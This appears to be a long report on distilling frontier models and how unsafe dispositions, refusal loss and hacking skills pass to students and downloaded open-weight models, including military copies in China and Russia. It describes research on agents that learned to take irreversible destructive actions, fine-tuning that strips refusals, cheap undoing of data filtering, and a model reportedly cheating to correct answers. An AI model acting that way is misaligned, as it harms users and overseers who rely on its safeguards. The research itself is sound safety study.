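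### The words that carry the difference

Tang and Yen looked for the parts of the answers that passed on the disposition. At each position, they gave both teachers the same preceding text and compared their most likely next tokens. They counted a token as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted it and the other teacher predicted a different one. Only about 2% of tokens qualified, and many were ordinary words such as "rather" and "hold", so a list of suspicious words could not filter them out. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the other teacher's.

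The researchers then trained new students without counting the divergence tokens in the loss. The difference between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the difference between the Qwen2.5 students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of other tokens reduced neither difference noticeably. Each divergence token carries much more of the disposition, on average, than other tokens do, but the rest of the text carries some too. A distiller could not easily use this method as a defence, because finding the tokens requires a second teacher without the fault.

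Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the disposition either. Tang and Yen had each of the three small models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher still produced the more cautious student. Among the Granite students, the difference was 22 points when Qwen2.5 did the paraphrasing, 15 when Ministral did and 7 when Granite did.

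A model that rewrites the teacher's answers can also pass on its own tendencies. When Ministral, the least cautious of the three, rewrote the answers, the Qwen2.5 students scored 10 to 27 points lower on harm avoidance than before distillation, whichever teacher had written the originals. Anthropic says Z.ai had Claude clean up distilled text, so Z.ai's models might have picked up some of Claude's habits.

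A student can learn the disposition even without training on any text the teacher wrote. In another experiment, Qwen2.5 and Granite wrote their own answers, and the teachers supplied only the probability of each token. Students scored by the harm-avoiding teacher were still 7 to 9 points more harm-avoiding than those scored by the harm-accepting one. The grades that DeepSeek reportedly got from Claude would give a student much less detail than a probability for every token.

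### Safety training after distillation

In Tang and Yen's experiments, safety training weakened an inherited disposition to accept harm but did not erase it. They tested students of the harm-accepting teacher and, for comparison, students of the original Qwen3-32B. Direct preference optimisation, which had improved refusals, also increased harm avoidance. In Granite, harm avoidance rose from 28% to 66% for the harm-accepting teacher's student and from 45% to 73% for the comparison student, which reduced the difference from 17 points to 7. In Qwen2.5, the difference fell only from 15 points to 13. Training on examples written specifically about choosing between people and operational goals did not close the difference either.

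Fine-tuning on supposedly safe answers, which had already backfired on refusals, also reduced harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students.

Refusal tests would have been misleading for the Qwen2.5 students after preference optimisation. The harm-accepting teacher's student looked slightly safer than the original teacher's student because it fulfilled 4% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7%. But it avoided harm in only 39% of ManagerBench cases, compared with 52% for the original teacher's student.

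### Agents that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents that can delete files and accounts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response. This teacher model then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files and preparing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete", "wipe" or "clean", and trained another copy of the same Llama model on the rest.

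On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual login activity, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the style of the teacher's plans, which were short and went straight to one action. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same style, chose a destructive action in 6.9% of trials.

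In a more realistic test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their commands took effect in a simulated environment. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. When a prompt clearly forbade destruction, the students still obeyed at least 97% of the time in nearly every test.

The results varied between training runs. On the ambiguous tasks, three students trained in the same way chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. A developer who trained and tested only one student could easily underestimate the danger.

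Better filtering did not make the students safer. Dang and colleagues asked another language model to look for any hint of destructive intent in the remaining plans, and it removed one of 1,200. The first filter may even have transmitted information itself, because it discarded 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans and left an unusual selection of tasks, even though each remaining plan looked innocent. This selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the tendency also passed between larger models whose plans the filter mostly kept.

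The evidence for transfer between different models is weaker here. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% before training, but one of its three training runs ended well below the starting level. The researchers also did not run a control for Qwen with the same style of plans, so some or all of the increase could have come from the style.

### How transfer grows with the teacher's fault

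König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a teacher has to misbehave before its student does in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by interfering with the models' internal activity at several strengths. They then had each weakened teacher answer the same harmless questions and trained a fresh copy of the same model on its answers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

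| Strength of interference | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The researchers divide the student's increase in unsafe answers by the teacher's. For Qwen2.5 at the greatest strength, this gives (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. The Qwen2.5 student became steadily less safe as its teacher did. The Llama-2 student stayed almost unchanged until its teacher was giving unsafe answers to nearly everything, and then its ratio reached 0.25 to 0.32. A Llama-2 student that appears safe is therefore poor evidence that its teacher is safe.

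These students lost refusals by learning from harmless answers, as many others have, but here most of the loss was due to the choice of teacher. Answers from the normal teachers raised unsafe output by only one or two points. The teacher and student in each pair shared a base model, so a teacher from another model family might have much less influence.

### Caution without refusals, and faults nobody tests for

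A Chinese laboratory that distils Claude uses a different base model and trains it on ordinary text, so imprinting is a better guide than the experiments with numbers to what its model will inherit. Tang and Yen's results suggest that such a model could gain some of Claude's caution and still refuse fewer harmful requests. After learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, the Qwen2.5 student's avoidance of harm to people in its own decisions rose from 35% to 59%, but the share of users' harmful requests it fulfilled also rose, from 12.5% to 22% on HarmBench and from 34% to 41% on SORRY-Bench.

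We can only guess how large this effect would be with Claude. Tang and Yen deliberately exaggerated their teachers' dispositions, and their students were far smaller than Kimi K3. But an unaltered teacher, Qwen3-32B, also raised harm avoidance in all three students, by 10 to 21 points. Some of that increase may have come from practice in step-by-step reasoning rather than from the teacher's caution.

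The same process can pass on a teacher's faults, including ones its developer never noticed. Distillation can also make teacher and student share weaknesses, as Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Users of open-weight models probably face the greatest risk of inheriting hidden faults. If two companies fine-tune the same Qwen model separately and one then trains its model on the other's outputs, the two models would have the common starting point that makes subliminal learning strongest.

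Egan and colleagues propose a way to find an inherited trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of one base model on several unrelated datasets from the same teacher, then look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy. This shared change should reflect a trait of the teacher, since the skills learned should vary with the dataset. Exaggerating the change makes the model bring up the trait in answers to unrelated questions, where a person can notice it. The method recovered animal preferences, but it requires the copies to have the same base parameters as the teacher. A laboratory that can access its teacher only through an API would have to test the student's behaviour instead, and such tests find only the faults that someone thinks to look for.

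## Dangerous skills the teacher withholds

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a distiller collects few examples of Fable 5's best hacking. If a student model learns only what appears in its teacher's outputs, it should be weak at the skills its teacher withholds. This would be an accidental safety benefit, because a copy that might lose the teacher's refusals would also lack some of the dangerous knowledge that made them necessary.

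The opposite view is that a student can rebuild the missing skills from general ones. Breaking into a computer takes programming, debugging and planning, and a distiller can collect many harmless examples of all three. The student's pretraining data may also have included text about hacking, and the developer can train the student further after distillation.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) supports the second view in hazardous chemistry. Fine-tuning open models on harmless answers from safeguarded frontier models closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous skill between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Withholding the dangerous answers may explain part of the remaining 60%, but the frontier model was probably also better at chemistry in general.

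### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The most discussed evidence for the first view is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In July, these British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3 could hack. The White House accuses Moonshot of training the model on Fable 5's answers.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a vulnerability into an attack. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

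The table includes GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The average ExploitBench score for the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
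| Step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms.

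Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network, so refusals probably don't explain its low scores. The institutes turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores therefore reflect differences in skill, and an ordinary customer of the American models would get much less help with hacking than the institutes did.

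The institutes call the results preliminary. They ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall rating of its hacking skill relies on ExploitBench alone. The zero in the table also doesn't rule out some skill, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. Such a model would still be far behind the leading ones, which succeeded on about half the tasks.

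### Whether distillation explains the gap

Kimi K3 was much closer to the leading models in general ability. It scored 60, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines nine tests of economically useful work. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most advanced hacking out of the training data, since a distiller cannot turn them off as the institutes did.

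This explanation is plausible, but an ordinary delay could also produce Kimi K3's results without any missing data. Open-weight models generally trail closed ones at hacking. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, and Kimi K3, a month newer, did somewhat better than GLM-5.2 but still worse than the leaders. However, a delay would not explain why Kimi K3 had nearly caught up in other work.

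Kimi K3 may trail the strongest American models at hacking because its teacher was weaker, rather than because a stronger teacher withheld answers. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's distillation mentions Opus, not Fable. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, and Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on both tests. If Moonshot distilled an Opus model of about that strength, Kimi K3 may already have matched its teacher.

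Z.ai's models are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling Claude too, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 stronger at hacking than in general. It matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. In Lebovic's hacking test, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1 both beat their alleged teacher. The large model of the previous Qwen generation had done very badly, so Qwen's skill appeared within one generation. A change in training explains that more easily than a change in what Claude was willing to answer.

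Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills. Only its training data could show whether it tried to collect hacking answers from Claude and failed, or never tried.

### How GLM-5.3 learned to hack

A month after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai showed how much a developer's own training can add. On 14 August 2026, it announced GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture and base model as GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved the model only by further fine-tuning, mostly reinforcement learning in simulated workspaces. The general scores below come from Artificial Analysis and the hacking scores from Z.ai's announcement. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in source code and confirm them by making the program fail.

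| Model | General ability | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | not given | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much lower at exploiting them. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

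GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have the same general score, but GLM-5.3 did far better on ExploitBench. General ability alone evidently doesn't determine how well a model can build exploits, which counts against the simplest version of the second view.

Z.ai attributes the improvement to its coding training, and its launch post described "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities", as quoted in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But Z.ai also trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model's skill at building exploits grew more than Z.ai had intended. "Emergent" is therefore at least partly accurate for the model's ability to build exploits, but not for its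 ability to find bugs.

The skills may also have come from Claude, which Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling shortly before the launch. Z.ai allegedly turned from Fable to models with weaker safeguards, which might have answered security questions that Fable would have blocked. But Z.ai reportedly used much of this traffic only to clean up text, which would teach a model little about hacking.

Both accounts could be true. Claude's answers might have taught GLM-5.3 to work through a large program methodically, and reinforcement learning could then have turned this into skill at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai has not disclosed GLM-5.3's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The practice environments are enough to explain some of the improvement. A computer can check whether an input crashes a program, so a model can learn from its own successes even if no teacher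 will demonstrate an attack.

GLM-5.3 has also shown hacking skill in tests that Z.ai did not choose. In Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits autonomously, and they report that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular also saw it succeed in multistage attacks, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

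Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April. By that comparison, withholding Mythos Preview from the public kept this level of skill out of open-weight models for about four months. During that time, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### Students that never had the skill

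Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai has published enough to distinguish what its model learned from a teacher from what it learned elsewhere. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) could make this distinction in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* because they trained small models themselves and knew exactly what data each was trained on. They studied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose a skill.

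In one experiment, researchers wanted a model to know English but not Korean. They trained a teacher on English only, then trained two students to match its output probabilities. One student started with random weights, and the other already knew both languages. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the teacher. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which the students had to know addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division, gave the same result.

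In a more realistic case, the teacher has the dangerous skill but has been trained to suppress it. Lee, Foote and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress Korean in a model, then distilled that model into a student with random weights. The student resisted relearning Korean much better than its teacher did, sometimes almost as well as a model that had never been trained on Korean. Results were worse when the unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, one method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and students distilled from that teacher relearned faster.

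The researchers also tested students that kept part of their old weights. If *w* stands for the weights of the model after unlearning, the student starts with

*w*′ = (1 − *α*)*w* + *αβN*

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets the size of the noise, and *α* runs from 0 to 1. At *α* = 0 the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, and at *α* = 1 nothing of the old weights remains. Higher values of *α* made the student slower to relearn the forbidden skill but also meant more training to restore its useful skills. For Korean, a value of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

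A laboratory that distils Claude normally starts from a model trained on much of the web, including a great deal about hacking, and leaves that model's weights intact at the start (*α* = 0). Like the student that already knew Korean, the model already has the knowledge, and Claude's refusal to discuss hacking cannot remove it. Starting from random weights would avoid the problem, but distilled answers alone provide far too little text to replace pretraining.

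These experiments also favour the student in one way, because it was trained on the teacher's full output probabilities. These included its probabilities on Korean text, where an unlearned teacher has been made uninformative on purpose. A distiller who collects only useful answers never trains a student on such outputs.

### Models that never read the material

Open-weight developers can withhold knowledge earlier, by removing dangerous material before pretraining. Someone who downloads such a model gets every parameter but not the withheld knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters to test how long the knowledge stays missing. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by discarding any that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology.

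The researchers tested the models on biology questions that could be relevant to weapons. Multiple-choice scores can be misleading here, since always picking the longest answer got 46% on the original test, where guessing would get 25%. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also scored the model's confidence in each answer separately. On the confidence measure, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general abilities.

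Filtering lasted much longer than other safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but left the filtered models as ignorant as before. A copier who fine-tunes a filtered model on something harmless therefore won't restore the missing knowledge by accident, although the same fine-tuning can remove refusals. Filtering also withstood direct training on the forbidden biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

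A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, both filtered and unfiltered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

Larger models seem to depend even more on having read the material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related biology by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth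 of the computing power.

A possible reason for the difference is that models can learn a surprising amount from small fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was trained on English pages but learned some French from short quotations in them. A distiller may benefit from the same effect. For example, an answer about repairing a program can explain a vulnerability in passing, and a classifier designed to detect requests to attack something might let it through.

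Lacking knowledge of a subject also doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model to learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

On the second view, a generally stronger model will recover missing skills by itself. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report one of the few measurements of this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict protein sequences, and removed all viral proteins from some models' training data. They then measured how closely each model's predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results.

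Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. General improvement therefore gave the filtered models about 36% of the unfiltered models' gain, though the uncertainty is wide, from 13% to 60%. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved essentially as much as the unfiltered ones. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, so the 36% figure may not hold for other viruses, let alone for hacking.

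Fine-tuning on the removed proteins was much more effective. It restored almost all the lost performance but made predictions about other proteins slightly worse. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost about $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. The 10,000 steps of resistance are impressive compared with other safeguards, but any laboratory that can afford to distil a frontier model could easily afford this retraining.

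This estimate assumes that an attacker already has the right data and knows how to fine-tune a model, which not all potential attackers do. A leading Chinese AI company has the expertise, and for hacking it can also create the data, as Z.ai did with its practice environments. Dangerous biology is probably harder, because checking whether a proposed organism works takes a laboratory and time, so a developer could not easily replace a teacher's missing answers with automatic practice. Withholding knowledge should therefore delay a copier longer in biology than in hacking, unless the missing material is already in a public database.

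## Fine-tuning downloaded foreign models, including for military use

A downloaded model starts out safer than a distilled one. A distilled model learns only the safety behavior that appears in its teacher's answers, whereas a downloaded chat model has the original's weights and, as long as nobody changes them, refuses the same requests. But people often download a model to change it, and the file doesn't include the software that protected the original on its developer's servers.

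### What the original host could do

Releasing a model's weights permanently ends its developer's ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A downloader that wants classifiers has to find or train its own, and nothing forces it to use any. T-Tech's *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes a Russian model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The model's public demonstration has no content filter on the server, so it relies on what the model itself learned. The demonstration also doesn't store conversations, which protects users' privacy but leaves T-Tech without the records it would need to monitor for misuse.

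A developer cannot use account bans to stop people from running a model they have downloaded. Meta's licence for Llama explicitly forbade military use, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, but Chinese military researchers could run the model without going through Meta. A developer can still publish a corrected version, but someone who has already fine-tuned the old one must repeat that work on the new one to benefit from the corrections.

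The new host can build replacements for all of these. In Russia the new host is often a large cloud company. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS together accounted for about 42% of the tokens that Yandex's AI platform processed in the first half of 2026. Sanctions have contributed by keeping many Western companies from operating officially in Russia and making Chinese models easier to pay for. Yandex could screen this traffic and ban customers, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI could not, because the models don't run on their machines.

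### Protections that remain possible

Some protections can still work after a model is released. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes two as especially important: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and auditing the model with full access to its weights before release. Auditors with full access can fine-tune the model themselves and measure how dangerous it might become in someone else's hands, which they cannot do by only sending prompts and reading answers.

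UK AISI took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering, so its recommendation is not an independent endorsement. Filtering alone also doesn't preserve refusals, so a filtered model may still provide whatever dangerous knowledge it has.

The other options are weaker. A developer can release a content filter with the model. Anyone can switch it off, but it still helps companies that want a safe product and don't know how to build a filter. Hidden marks in the weights can help investigators recognise a copy, though a determined copier can remove them. A developer can also release a model in stages and check who its early users are, which could keep it from a sanctioned army until the weights become public. Withdrawing the download after that can slow the model's spread.

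### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show that ordinary fine-tuning could undo safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness. Both models became more harmful, but much less than after training designed to remove their refusals. That kind of training is cheap, so a copier who doesn't want refusals can remove them.

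Qi and colleagues suggested that the accidental damage might occur because the model forgets its safety training, or because learning to be more helpful conflicts with refusing.

The same thing happens to newer models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports on two chat models fine-tuned on Alpaca, one of the collections used in 2023. Training all the weights on 100 examples took only 25 updates. The researchers also tried the lighter LoRA method. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would get 25%.

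| Model and method | Complied before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU, before → after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% → 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% → 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% → 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% → 71.7% |

The most alarming results come from training that also ruined the model. After 5,000 examples, Llama did hardly better than guessing on MMLU, which a competent team would notice and fix by choosing gentler settings. The LoRA results better indicate what a careful developer can expect. Qwen remained fairly safe, but Llama complied with almost half of the harmful requests. Llama's knowledge score barely changed, so a team that tested only knowledge would have missed the problem.

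Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening the model's refusals. The researchers trained another version of Llama on about 10,000 additional refusals, until it refused every harmful request in the test. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it complied with 59.6% of those harmful requests. Choosing the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety helped somewhat, but the ordinary Llama still complied with 52.7% of the harmful requests.

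To find out whether the models had really forgotten how to refuse, the researchers looked at how they chose the first word of a reply. At each layer, they calculated

*m* = *r* − *c*

where *r* is the highest score of any word that signals a refusal and *c* is the highest score of any word that signals compliance. The model leans towards refusing when *m* is positive. In the fine-tuned Llama, *r* still rose through the middle and later layers, but *c* rose earlier and further, so *m* never became positive. The tendency to refuse had survived, but a stronger tendency to answer outweighed it.

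They also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the difference in *m*. That result was close to inevitable, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. The small amount of retraining the models needed is better evidence against forgetting. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The experiments covered only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly in English. If the result also holds for larger models, a copier who wants refusals back can restore them in an afternoon, and the main obstacle is noticing that the model has stopped refusing.

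### Weights that resist change

Researchers have tried to build models whose refusals survive fine-tuning, so far with little success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defences, and made every one much more harmful while keeping most of its general ability. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to change as those with 8 billion.

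The defences did slightly better against harmless fine-tuning. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, an undefended Llama 3 scored 0.35 on average after this fine-tuning, compared with 0.26 for a version with a defence called CRL. These figures are close to the worst case, because Hossain and colleagues tried many training settings and reported the most harmful result that preserved the model's ability. Another defence, TAR, made deliberate tampering somewhat less effective, but even before any tampering it cut the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from about 0.45 to 0.18. Few developers would accept that loss, and a copier who wanted a capable model would download a different one.

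### Documented copies in China and Russia

The table lists the best-documented cases in countries under US technology restrictions. In the last column, "none known" means no public test is known, though there may have been a secret one.

| System | Base model | Use | Published safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, China (2024) | Meta's Llama 2 13B | Intelligence and operational decisions | None known |
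| Xi'an planning system, China | DeepSeek | Comparing battle scenarios | None known |
| T-pro-it-1.0, Russia | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Civilian, as a base for other products | None on the model card |
| T-pro 2.0, Russia (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | Civilian assistant | None among the main results |
| Various military applications, Russia | Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek | Command and decision support, partly experimental | None known |

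ChatBIT became public through a Reuters report in November 2024, which The Japan Times (2024) also published. Six Chinese researchers had described the system in a paper that June. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, 20 times as many examples as the largest set in the Llama 3.1 experiments. Training on that many could easily have weakened any refusals the model had. But the press accounts don't make clear whether the researchers began with Llama's chat version or with the purely pretrained one, which would have had few refusals to weaken.

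It is also unclear how much ChatBIT mattered. Fortune (2024) was sceptical about the story and pointed out that Llama was a year old by then. Days after the story appeared, Meta allowed US military contractors to use Llama for similar purposes.

China's military researchers now have strong domestic models to choose from. In a later investigation, Reuters found several army procurement documents that mention DeepSeek and one that mentions Qwen, according to The Decoder. These documents show what the army wanted to buy, which is weaker evidence of military use than a system in service would be. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system analysed 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. That speed doesn't show that the analysis was good.

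Russia's T-pro 2.0 combines fine-tuning with distillation. T-Tech, the technology company behind T-Bank, replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens in Qwen's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones so that the model could process Russian more efficiently. It then trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, with all the answers rewritten by a much larger Qwen model. Next, it trained the model on about 500,000 more examples, most with answers from the larger Qwen model or DeepSeek-V3. Finally, T-Tech applied direct preference optimisation, using a separate reward model to score answers.

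Each stage could have changed Qwen's refusals. The training was far longer than in the experiments that erased refusals, but the teacher models were safety-trained, so their answers may have included some refusals. *T-pro 2.0* mentions "toxicity and safety filtering" during the later training, and its main results cover knowledge, conversation and reasoning. Sending a few hundred harmful requests in Russian to both T-pro and the original Qwen would show how much of Qwen's safety behavior T-pro kept.

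T-Tech was more candid about the earlier version, *T-pro-it-1.0*. In the model card, it warns that the model is not a ready-to-use assistant and makes whoever deploys it responsible for any further safety training and oversight. Alibaba's safety work therefore passes through both T-Tech and the deploying company before it reaches a user, and the deploying company may assume that T-Tech has checked it.

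The AI Alliance, a Russian industry association, published an expert's description of its members' models, including T-Pro, as "a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers". This may be fair for models that Russian companies pretrained themselves, such as some of Yandex's, but T-Pro's abilities and any remaining refusals originated in a model trained by Alibaba.

Evidence about the Russian armed forces is less specific. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russian developers adapt Qwen, Llama and Mistral for military use and run them on closed premises. Another CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia also uses DeepSeek for government and military applications. The researchers relied on Russian military journals, official statements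 and more than 150 Telegram channels, which are good sources on what developers are trying but less reliable on what works. Russian specialists consider their military text analysis early and experimental, far behind their systems for recognising images and sounds.

### Iran and North Korea

There is much less public evidence on Iran and North Korea. T2COM (2025), a US Army paper, examines AI-enabled weapons in Iran, North Korea, China and Russia, but it does not confirm that Iran or North Korea has built a military system on a particular foreign model. This is weak evidence that they have not, because someone can download a model through an intermediary and run it on a closed network without the developer finding out. The ChatBIT researchers published a paper and T-Tech wanted customers, but a secret Iranian or North Korean programme has no comparable reason to reveal what it uses.

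### What a military system still needs

Refusals that protect the public when people use a civilian chatbot can get in the way of military work. An intelligence officer may need to ask how an explosive works or which bridge an enemy convoy depends on, and a model that refuses to answer is no use for this work. An army therefore has reason to welcome the loss of these refusals or to remove them deliberately. It can also replace some system-level safeguards with its own controls, such as restricted accounts and logs of every request, and may monitor its users more closely than a commercial host does.

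Removing refusals may have side effects, because training on a narrow harmful task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on tasks such as writing insecure code led to broadly misaligned behaviour in up to half of cases. Military dialogues are very different from insecure code, so this may not have happened to ChatBIT. But an army would want to know whether training a model to help with attacks had also made it less honest with the army's own officers.

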